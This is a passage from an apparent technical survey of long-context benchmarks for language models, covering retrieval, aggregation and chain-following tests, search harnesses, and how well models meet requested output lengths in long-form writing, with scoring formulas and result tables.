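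Scores also depend on the surrounding text. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages that a search system picked as relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did.

### Counting across a whole text

Oolong tests aggregation. In its constructed half, the model gets a long list of short records and a question about the whole list, such as which category is the most common or how many records fall into one category. The input doesn't include category labels, so the model must classify each record and then count the results. Categories and dates must match the answer key exactly. A wrong number earns partial credit that shrinks quickly with the size of the error. If each unit of error cut the remaining score by a quarter, a count off by one would earn 0.75 and a count off by four would earn 0.32.

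Small mistakes add up in this kind of task. A model that misjudges 2% of the records makes about one mistake in a list of 50 and 16 in a list of 800, though some of them cancel out. The scores in *Oolong* (2025) fall steeply with length:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 |
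| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of these five models on the shortest lists and last on the longest, though its score on LongBench Pro barely moved between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. RULER found in 2024 that a model's effective context length, the input length up to which it still performs well, rarely exceeded half of the window its developer claimed. But this length also depends on the task. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's is at least 256,000 tokens on LongBench Pro and well under 32,000 on Oolong.

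### Following a chain of links

GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, turns the lawyer's question about the manager into an abstract puzzle. The input is a long list of one-way links between points, and a larger network makes a longer input. One type of question asks for all the points a given number of steps from a starting point. With people as the points and "told" as the link, a tiny version looks like this:

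- electrician → supervisor
- deputy → manager
- supervisor → deputy
- supervisor → clerk
- clerk → cleaner

To identify who got the news exactly two steps from the electrician, the model has to find the electrician's line, which leads to the supervisor, and then the supervisor's lines, which lead to the deputy and the clerk. For three steps, it also has to find the lines that start with the deputy and the clerk. The deputy's line is near the top of the list, before the lines that show it is relevant, so one pass through the list is not enough.

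The score is F1 over the set of names. If a model answers "deputy, clerk, manager" to the two-step question, two of its three names are right and no correct name is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

GraphWalks also has questions where the model must find every point that links to a given point. One pass through the list is enough to answer these, so they are closer to aggregation than to reasoning. An average GraphWalks score therefore combines aggregation and reasoning.

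### How well one reading score predicts another

Developers like these tests because they are easy to make and grade. They help in choosing a model only if the models that do well on them also do well on realistic work.

Yen and colleagues checked this with 35 instruction-tuned models, using inputs of 128,000 tokens. They computed the rank correlation between each artificial task and realistic ones, such as answering questions about novels and summarizing legal documents. No artificial task had an average correlation above 0.8, and every correlation for the plain needle test was 0.8 or lower.

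The mixture of very small models with GPT-4o inflates the rank correlation of 0.8. Most models also scored close to either 100% or zero on the needle test, so it cannot rank the good ones. Yen and colleagues found that questions whose evidence sits among other passages on the same subject were a better predictor. Scores on one such dataset, HotpotQA, had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels.

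Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 newer models, using MRCR for retrieval, Oolong for aggregation and GraphWalks for reasoning. They added four applied tasks: answering questions from a large collection of passages, learning a labeling scheme from examples, understanding code, and remembering a long conversation. They also included LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, but kept those tests at their original lengths.

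The average rank correlation between the seven tasks with adjustable length was 0.64 at 128,000 tokens. Code lowers this average, so most of the tasks are more closely related than it suggests. The six correlations that involve code average 0.30, with only 0.07 between code and retrieval, while the other 15 average 0.78. Retrieval, aggregation and reasoning are easy to tell apart in the fire inquiry, but the correlations between them are 0.80, 0.86 and 0.79, so the 26 models rank in much the same order on all three.

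Huang and colleagues then averaged each model's three basic scores and its four applied scores. At 128,000 tokens, a straight-line prediction of the applied average from the basic one accounted for 61% of the variance between models. The remaining differences are large enough to mislead a buyer. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the basic tasks and 6th on the applied ones, while GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on the basic tasks and 12th on the applied ones.

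### Scoring a whole curve instead of one length

Since scores fall with length at different rates, a test at a single length can flatter a model that is about to collapse. Huang and colleagues ran each task at up to eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, each double the last, and calculated the area under the curve of scores:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. For each stretch between two neighboring lengths, the formula takes the average of the two scores and weights it by the width of the stretch. Applied to GPT-5's Oolong scores, it works like this:

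| Stretch (thousands of tokens) | Width | Average of the two scores | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 8 | 85.0 | 7% |
| 16 to 32 | 16 | 80.3 | 13% |
| 32 to 64 | 32 | 68.7 | 27% |
| 64 to 128 | 64 | 53.8 | 53% |

The result is 63.4, while the plain average of GPT-5's five scores is 70.8. The formula puts more than half the weight on the longest stretch. For a curve that runs to a million tokens, the stretch above 512,000 gets about half the weight, so the score mostly reflects how well a model handles extremely long inputs.

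Huang and colleagues calculated the overall score as the harmonic mean of the basic average, the applied average, and the average of LongBench v2 and AA-LCR. One low score pulls down a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, so scores of 90, 90 and 30 give 54 instead of 70.

Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the curve up to 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 on the curve up to a million. GPT-5.2 fell from 4th to 8th, and its retrieval score dropped from 88.2 to 47.3, although it still scored 98.0 at learning from examples. Huang and colleagues describe the reshuffling as substantial, since 20 of the 26 models changed places. But 13 of those moved by only one place, and the rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.98. It is so high partly because LongBench v2 and AA-LCR contribute the same numbers to both scores. Some of the falls happened because the testing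 program cut the middle out of texts that were too long for a model's context window.

Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries on the grounds that nobody can yet score a long summary in a way that doesn't depend on the grader. Word overlap is a poor guide to quality, and when a language model does the grading, the results change with the version of that model. Results from Yen and colleagues support this concern. When they scored GPT-4o's summaries of legal documents by word overlap, the score rose only from 22.2 to 23.8 as the model saw more of the documents. When an earlier version of GPT-4o judged the same summaries, the score rose from 43.0 to 53.5. But the omission leaves a benchmark meant to cover long-context ability broadly with no measure of summarizing, the one common long-input task that ends in a stretch of connected prose.

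### What makes a question hard, apart from length

Length alone seems to do some harm. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put everything a model needed at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

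Adding blank space to a prompt can be enough to make a model fail at simple reasoning. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then replied that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues tested copying and solving in separate runs. A model that can copy a problem when told to may still fail to use it when asked for the solution, so "perfect retrieval" may be a slight overstatement. Their remedy also suggests this, since GPT-4o's RULER scores rose by up to 4% when it first copied out the evidence and then answered from that short copy.

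The effect also varied among the stronger models of the time. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on school math problems fell from 87.8 to 80.8, while a Gemini model's rose from 83.2 to 89.4. Reasoning models may be less prone to the effect. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 11 of 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their overall score between the two curves, while the other models lost 20% to 60%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reasoning models also differ from the rest in other ways.

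Two questions about texts of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, put numbers on three of the reasons:

- **Scope** is the share of the text that counts as evidence.
- **Dispersion** is the share of all the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- **Depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

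Suppose the evidence for an answer in the fire inquiry is three emails of 100 tokens each, starting at tokens 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The scope is 300 out of 100,000 tokens, or 0.3%. Of the 99,700 irrelevant tokens, 79,800 lie between the first and last emails, so the dispersion is 0.80. The question about the inspector's date has a depth of one. The question about the manager has a depth of at least four, because it requires following three links in the chain and then comparing dates.

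Qin and colleagues measured these properties for 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources and tested four models on them. In half of the questions, the evidence made up less than 0.66% of the text. They estimated how much the score would change if one property rose from a low value for its task (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th) while the others stayed the same. The estimated drop was 2.1 points for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion, compared with 1.7 for length. Extra length also lowered scores more when the evidence was spread out, by 2.0 points rather than 1.1. LongBench Pro's lower scores on tasks that need the full context are consistent with this.

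These effects are small and come from observational data. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly *higher* when scope was wider. The depth figures are also uncertain, because the two language models that drew up the chains of steps agreed on the depth of only 66% of the questions.

Artificial tasks can vary one property at a time, and the effects are then enormous. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 26,000 random strings of letters, some 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one place where five in a row are in alphabetical order. Then they changed the task while keeping the length the same. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with each model set to high reasoning effort:

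| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five strings in order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run in order, without being told its length | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the five, with eight near-misses scattered through the text | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the five, with the same near-misses grouped around the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near-miss is a run of five with one pair swapped. Eight of them were enough to severely lower every model's score when they were far apart, but scores recovered fully when the near-misses were grouped together. Perhaps a cluster of almost-sorted strings is easy to notice, leaving the model only a small area to check.

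Models failed mainly because they ran out of room for their working, which was capped at 16,000 output tokens. When Jain and Velingker raised the cap to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. They then used shorter strings, so the same 128,000 tokens of input held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000, and the score fell to 10%. So what looks like reading ability is partly the amount of searching a model can do before it has to answer.

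### When the model can search the text

Up to this point, the model has had the whole text in its window. Many current systems put the text in a file instead and let the model search it, open parts of it and run small programs on it. Researchers call the software that does this a harness. *LongHarness Bench* tests the same models with and without one. Its four tasks have inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens or a little more, and an answer counts only if it is completely right. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with direct reading and with two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, along with its score on 50 Oolong questions:

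| Task | Direct reading (%) | mini-swe-agent (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five people who meet several conditions | 58 | 42 | 56 |
| Find the 15 memos that contradict the others | 44 | 100 | 10 |
| Trace a calculation through 320 program records | 94 | 88 | 96 |
| Find pairs of programs that do the same thing | 44 | 42 | 0 |
| Oolong at 128,000 tokens | 64 | 86 | 74 |

The memo task shows how a harness can change the ability being tested. The 700 memos contain 2,500 statements about people and things. One statement is that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she is on duty on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third that the algebra teacher is on duty on Friday afternoon. The contradiction appears only when all three are combined. A model that reads the memos directly has to keep track of all the statements. With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected them in a table and wrote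 a short program to check them against each other. It got every item right, at half the cost of reading directly. With OpenCode, the same model often reread the memos in overlapping batches, and its score dropped to 10%.

Oolong also gets easier with tools, for a similar reason. The model can judge the records a few at a time and have a program count the results, so it no longer has to keep a tally over a long text. There is no such shortcut for finding people who meet several conditions, because the evidence is in ordinary prose, where "a fondness for watermelon" has to count as enjoying fruit. On this task, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with each of the study's four harnesses than by direct reading, either slightly or much worse depending on the harness. GLM-5.3, however, never found the right five people by direct reading but got 66% of the items right with mini-swe-agent.

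Weaker models gained more from harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B scored zero on all four tasks by direct reading, but it averaged 38.5% with its best harness. GLM-5.3 went from 9.5% to 42.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 60% to 68%. A ranking by direct reading can therefore look quite different once each model has tools.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *You don't need long context* that long context windows may be unnecessary. They stored each text as files, gave the model search commands, and limited its window to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. When the conversation neared the limit, the model wrote a summary of its progress and started a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's score on RULER rose from 62.5% to 95.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 65.5% to 96.4%. Both models found every needle in the haystack test.

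The comparison with direct reading is not entirely fair. The RULER texts were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, so Opus 4.5, whose window holds 200,000, could not have read them whole. GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger window, but it may not have received full texts either. On BABILong, which hides short facts in books of 64,000 to a million tokens, the published token counts for direct reading average about 126,000 per question. If the five lengths were equally common, the average text was about three times that long. Some of the gain from searching probably comes from having access to the whole text.

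AA-LCR gives a cleaner comparison because its document sets fit in both models' context windows. With search, Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 84%, too large a gain to be chance on 100 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 82% to 83%. Searching made up for weak reading in Opus 4.5, the older model.

A needle test with search tools mostly measures whether the model picks good search terms. If the needle contains the word "locker", one command finds it, and the length of the haystack hardly matters. A NoLiMa needle is a little harder, since a search for "Dresden" finds nothing and the model has to think of the city's landmarks. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long window. They also point out that a summary can lose a detail that later matters, and that the model can recover it only if the harness has kept a full record to search.

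On all 503 questions of LongBench v2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.6% with search tools and a window of 16,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 scored 64.6% by direct reading, but the two scores come from different tests. The study's supposed full-text baseline, which scored 70.8%, also seems to have involved selective reading, since it took in about 18,000 new tokens per question and half of the texts are longer than 70,000 tokens.

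## What long-form generation is, and whether models reach the length asked for

Search tools let a model answer questions about a text too long for its context window. Similarly, a program can produce a long text by asking a model for one chapter at a time and joining the results. A definition of long-form generation therefore has to specify whether such joined text counts, as well as how long the output must be.

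Long-form generation means writing one connected text of several thousand tokens or more, in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues count a model as a long-output model only if the text it writes is coherent and meaningful as well as long.

Suppose a user asks for a 10,000-word article on the Roman Empire and wants every section to open with a date. A good reply meets six separate demands:

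- It runs to about 10,000 words.
- It follows the instructions throughout, so section 19 opens with a date just as section 1 did.
- It gets the facts right, for example by placing Augustus before Nero.
- It stays consistent. If section 3 gives the empire 60 million people at its height, section 12 should not give it 20 million.
- It follows a plan, and doesn't spend 7,000 words on the first century and hurry through the rest.
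- Its prose is worth reading, which it would not be if every section closed with the same remark about Rome's legacy.

A model can fail any one of these while meeting the others. Only the first is easy to measure, since a program can count words. That is probably why researchers have measured length more thoroughly than anything else about long outputs.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

A reasoning trace is not long-form generation, even when it is long and each step depends on the ones before. A reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens of working and then a one-line answer, but the user asked for the answer, and a grader usually scores only that. In its working, the model may also make mistakes, contradict itself and start again, which is useful in a calculation but would ruin an article.

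Such traces show that models can keep producing text for a long time. In the public datasets that *SnowballCost* (2026) compares, 99% of ordinary chat replies are under 4,000 tokens. In four collections of reasoning output, the 99th percentile falls between 16,000 and 22,000 tokens. A model that stops an essay at 2,000 words is therefore able to write more tokens than that.

A hundred short answers in one reply fail the shuffling test, since they could come in any order. They show whether a model can get to the end of a list without losing its place. Whether a 5,000-line table passes depends on its rows. If each row gives a town and its population, the table is 5,000 short answers. In a loan schedule, each row starts from the balance in the row above, so a mistake on line 40 makes the next 4,960 lines wrong. That output is connected, but it still shows nothing about how well a model writes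 prose.

Summarizing a novel in 600 words requires reading a long input but writing only about 800 tokens, so it is a long-context task rather than long-form generation.

The last case is a book that a program assembles by calling a model once per chapter. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked GPT models for a story of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts of about 10,000 tokens each, because earlier versions limited the length of a single reply. Each part was long-form generation by itself. The whole book is too, but the model and the program produce it together. If the program keeps the plan and decides when a chapter is finished, the book is weak evidence of what the model could write alone.

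A program used with a model can also make it harder to reach the requested length. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that checks a story for errors as the model writes it and sends faulty passages back for repair. GPT-5 reached the shortest of the three target lengths, but did not reliably reach the other two, which were two and four times as long. When the checker reported many errors, the model sometimes fixed them but fell short of the target length.

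### The 2,000-word ceiling

In 2024, models that could read 100,000 tokens usually wrote fewer than 2,000 words when a user asked for 10,000. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *LongWriter* with 48 prompts, made by asking for eight pieces of writing at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. All eight models they tested reached a maximum of around 2,000 words. When the request went beyond 10,000 words, the average reply got shorter because models refused more often. No reply reached its output cap, so the caps did not cause the short replies.

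In the WildChat conversations, over 1% of prompts explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words. This share is small, but it is stronger evidence of demand than a model's estimate of how long a reply should be.

Quan, Tang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen group found the same ceiling in four models in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts* (2024). They then tried to force longer replies by changing the settings that control how a model picks its next token, for instance by setting a minimum length. The replies got longer, but people rated them much lower once they passed 2,000 words, so stopping too early was not the models' only problem.

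Both teams blamed the last stage of training. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, including whole books, and then fine-tune it on requests paired with good replies. Most of those replies are short, and each ends with a marker that means the reply is finished, so the model learns where replies tend to end as well as what they contain.

Bai and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same 9-billion-parameter model three times. They started from 180,000 examples and removed all replies above a certain length:

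| Longest reply kept (words) | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Their training sets differ by only about 3,400 of the 180,000 examples, yet the model's longest output doubled. The experiment covers only one small model, though. Removing the long replies also removed the kinds of request that call for them, so some of the effect may come from training on fewer essays and reports, whatever their length.

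### Planning, writing in sections, and training on the result

Bai and colleagues exceeded this length limit with a program called AgentWrite. It first prompts the model to plan the text paragraph by paragraph, with a main point and a word count of 200 to 1,000 for each. It then prompts the model to write the paragraphs one at a time, supplying the original request, the whole plan and everything written so far each time.

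This turns one long writing task into many short ones but adds a lot of reading. For a 10,000-word article in 20 paragraphs of 500 words, the model reads 9,500 words of its own text before writing the last paragraph, and 95,000 words over the whole article. This reading improves the writing. When Bai and colleagues had the model write the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the others, their quality score for requests of 4,000 words or more fell from 87.5 to 80.9, and coherence fell most.

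With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's output grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The longer texts had more breadth and depth but were slightly less coherent and clear. The model sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often stopped to sum up.

Bai and colleagues then used AgentWrite to make training data, having GPT-4o answer 6,000 real requests that called for more than 2,000 words each. The answers, between 2,000 and 32,000 words long, became the LongWriter-6k dataset. Mixed with the 180,000 ordinary examples, they made up about 3% of the training data. That was enough for the 9-billion-parameter model to write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single reply without AgentWrite. Fewer than 100 of the examples were longer than 20,000 words, which may be why the model's new limit is about that length.

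A second experiment showed that long replies in the training data were not sufficient, and that the model also had to learn which requests they belong to. Bai and colleagues made 6,000 more examples by starting from long web texts and having a model write a request to go with each. These replies were just as long, at 2,000 to 32,000 words, but the trained model still scored zero for length on the longest requests. Bai and colleagues suspect that the web texts were messy and that the invented requests didn't resemble real ones.

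Quan and colleagues trained models to write longer replies without using a stronger model. The model writes a reply, expands the first half, and then uses that expansion as a pattern for lengthening the rest, which roughly doubles the reply. They fine-tune the model on the longer replies and repeat the process. They report that this raised the output length of the Qwen2.5 models from 1,000 words to 8,000.

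### How LongBench-Write scores a reply

To test the results, Bai and colleagues built LongBench-Write, a set of 120 requests in English and Chinese, each with an explicit word count. Unlike LongBench, it measures writing. The median request is for 1,550 words, and 62 are for fewer than 2,000, so only the other 58 clearly meet the definition of long-form generation.

Each reply gets a length score and a quality score. If the user asks for l words and the model writes l′, the length score is

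- for a reply that is too short: 100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2)
- for a reply that is too long: 100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3)

If a user asks for 10,000 words and gets 6,000, the ratio of requested to actual length, l/l′, is 1.667. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.667, and half of that is 0.333, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.333), or 66.7. A reply of 5,000 words scores 50, and one of 3,333 words or fewer scores zero. Replies that are too long lose points more slowly, so one of 20,000 words also scores 66.7.

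For quality, GPT-4o graded each reply on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, with instructions to ignore length. The overall score is the average of length and quality. Here are the overall scores of some 2024 models, along with their two scores on requests for 4,000 words or more:

| Model | Overall, all requests | Length, longest requests | Quality, longest requests |
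|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.3 | 0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| LongWriter-9B-DPO | 84.0 | 90.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o with AgentWrite | 89.1 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

On the longest requests, GPT-4 Turbo always wrote less than a third of the requested length, but the judge still gave those replies 78.7 for quality. Because the overall score averages length and quality, a reply that scores zero for length can still get nearly 40 points. GPT-4o's overall score of 78.6 doesn't show that it failed almost every long request.

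Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on LongBench-Write in *POLARIS*. The overall scores they report match the product of the length and quality scores rather than the average. Multiplying is stricter, since a zero for length gives zero overall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both got 98.4 for quality from a Gemini judge, so they differ only in their length scores, 84.7 and 88.1 respectively.

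### Counting words, and losing count

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies length by itself. It combines each of 360 tasks, such as answering questions, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 items. For "equal to" items, the deviation d is the reply's length minus the target, divided by the target. The score is 100 × e^(5d) for a reply that is too short and 100 × e^(−2d) for one that is too long.

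This is much harsher than the LongBench-Write formula. For a request of 10,000 words, the two formulas give:

| Words written | LongBench-Write length score | LIFEBench length score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 8 |
| 6,000 | 67 | 14 |
| 9,000 | 94 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 93 | 67 |
| 20,000 | 67 | 14 |

On "equal to" requests, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The scoring is strict, since a model that always wrote 10% too little would score only 61. Even allowing for that, results on long requests were poor, with no model consistently scoring above 40 at 4,096 words or more. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 75.4, and missed the target by 13% on average.

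Zhang and colleagues then asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer from models with smaller output caps. Only seven of the 26 models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently met the target in the longest tenth of their replies. Only two, both Qwen models, did so in the longest quarter.

Part of the problem is that models are poor at counting the words they have written. When Zhang and colleagues had them add a word count to the end of each reply, models typically counted too few words in short texts and too many in long ones. If a model counts 8,000 words when it has written 4,000, it will stop there. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the word count the user had asked for, regardless of how much it had written. In other cases models did not complete the task, for example because they ended early or refused. When they were asked for 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of replies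 on average.

Reasoning helped some models. In its reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a reply, counted the words and revised it before answering. This partly worked for short texts but failed for long ones. But when Zhang and colleagues compared six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models, each pair from the same family, the reasoning model did worse in two. In one of these pairs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.3.

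Longer prompts also made length control worse. Zhang and colleagues cut the same documents to three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asked models to continue them. Scores for 21 of the 26 models fell markedly as the input grew. Large context windows did not help, and LongWriter-8B, which was trained for long output, had the biggest drop. On requests for 8,192 words, LongWriter-8B and the 9-billion-parameter LongWriter model scored 22 and 32 points higher than their ordinary versions. Over all lengths, however, LongWriter-8B missed the target by 102% on average, compared with 70% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

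### The same request five times

Most of these tests run each prompt once. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs each prompt in the VOLTBench benchmark five times and measures how much the length varies. The prompts ask for between 5 and 500 chapters, each with a minimum word count, and the longest outputs would be around 100,000 words. Tasks include stories, diaries and structured material such as libraries of Python functions.

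The main measure of instability is the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their mean. These are results for a story in 100 sections, where the target works out at 20,000 words:

| Model | Average length (words) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 9% |
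| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45% |

By this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the steadiest model, because it stopped after two sections every time. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern on another benchmark and called it pseudo-stability. They evaluate volatility together with measures of text quality. LongWriter-8B wrote by far the most, but two runs of the same prompt could easily differ by thousands of words. It also got the lowest quality score for its stories.

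The models failed in two main ways. Some stopped early and ended with a phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Others wrote the first few sections and jumped to the last. Models failed on about half of the requests for up to 50 sections, and none completed a request for more than 50. He and colleagues also gave special instructions for some sections, such as including a keyword or starting the first word with a given letter. The 500-section version had these instructions for 100 sections, and no model followed more than 40 of them.

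He and colleagues then made the small Qwen2.5-7B write longer without further training, by adjusting its choices during generation. Their method, GLoBo, blocks the end marker and sign-off phrases until the final section. Once a section has reached its length, GLoBo makes the next section's title much more likely at the end of the current sentence. The model's average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, with a variation of 14%. The LLM judge scored the stories 86.7%, the same as before.

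Quan and colleagues had found that forced length ruins quality, and differences in method may explain why this result differs. GLoBo forbids the model to stop, but it also gives it a fresh heading every 200 words or so, and sections that short may suit a weak model much better than one continuous essay. Quan and colleagues also relied on human graders, while most of the quality evidence for GLoBo comes from a model.

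### What 2026 models write when asked for 10,000 words

He and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones write far more. In the story benchmark from *Lost in Stories* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 9,000. Other models of the same period still wrote much less, such as Grok-4, which averaged 2,765.

Rajendhran and colleagues provide the clearest figures for longer requests. They asked for 180 stories in six length bands and divided the number of words each model wrote by the number requested, so 1.00 is exact:

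| Model | 1,000–2,000 words | 4,000–6,000 words | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The best models no longer have the output-length limit seen in 2024. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write about 10,000 words when a user asks for that many. Google's models still fall well short, though they write more than asked on short stories.

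Results in the highest band may understate how much some models can write. Rajendhran and colleagues gave the four proprietary models an output budget of 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, so a 12,000-word story barely fit, and any reasoning that counted against the budget would have left less room. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote perhaps 5,700 words in that band, less than half of what the budget allowed, and its ratio was already down to 0.85 for stories of 6,000 to 8,000 words.

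Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, gave models much more room and saw the same split. The study overlaps in authorship with *POLARIS*, so it isn't fully independent, but it is much larger, with 10,272 story prompts and an average target of 6,242 words:

| Model | Average length (words) | Average miss | Stories within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
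| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 39.9% | 12.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash could have written up to 65,536 tokens and the others up to 128,000, so the caps don't explain why three of them wrote about half of what the prompts asked for. GPT-5.4's average looks accurate only because stories that were too long offset stories that were too short. Fewer than one in ten of its stories came within 10% of the target, and its average miss was the largest of the five. This is probably because its errors depend on the length requested. Rajendhran and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrote 50% more than the shortest requests asked for and slightly too little for the longest.

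The newest models sometimes write more than they are asked to. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limited each brief to 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never exceeded the limit. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 and exceeded it in 27 of 30 briefs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 and exceeded it every time. Gemini models, which write too little when asked for a long story, can therefore far exceed the limit on a short plan.

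Models write briefly when no length is requested. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), average reply length across 28 topics ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3.

The longest story in the study by Rajendhran and colleagues was about 12,000 words, or some 16,000 tokens. That is an eighth of the 128,000 tokens that several current models allow. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can clearly write a long short story in one reply, but none of these studies tested whether the newest models could write a whole novel that way.

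### A text of the right length can still be a bad one

Length scores are of limited use because models that write the right amount don't necessarily write well. In their LongWeave benchmark, which asked for texts of up to 8,000 tokens, Xiao and colleagues found no direct relationship between how much a model wrote and how well it did the task. Many of the wordier models scored lower.

A model can reach a requested word count by repeating itself. LongWriter-Zero-32B, which was trained specifically for long output, wrote 1.03 times the requested length in the 8,000-to-12,000-word band, closer to the target than either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. But much of its text was repetitive, and GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave its stories in that band a score of −41.2 on a scale from −159 to 108. Human-written stories scored 71.4. Rajendhran and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model directly on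 human stories. In the same band, it came within 10% of the requested length on average and scored −71.2.

Writing too little can make a model look better than it is. Gemma 4 31B scored 47.1 in that band, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 52.7, but it had written only about a third of each story. A short text gives the model fewer chances to contradict itself and the judge fewer sentences to fault. Gemma's penalty for incoherence rose by only 15% from the shortest stories to the longest, while the penalty for the small Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote 88% of the requested length, rose by 72%. Judged on quality scores alone, as in many comparisons, Gemma would have seemed more reliable at writing long stories.

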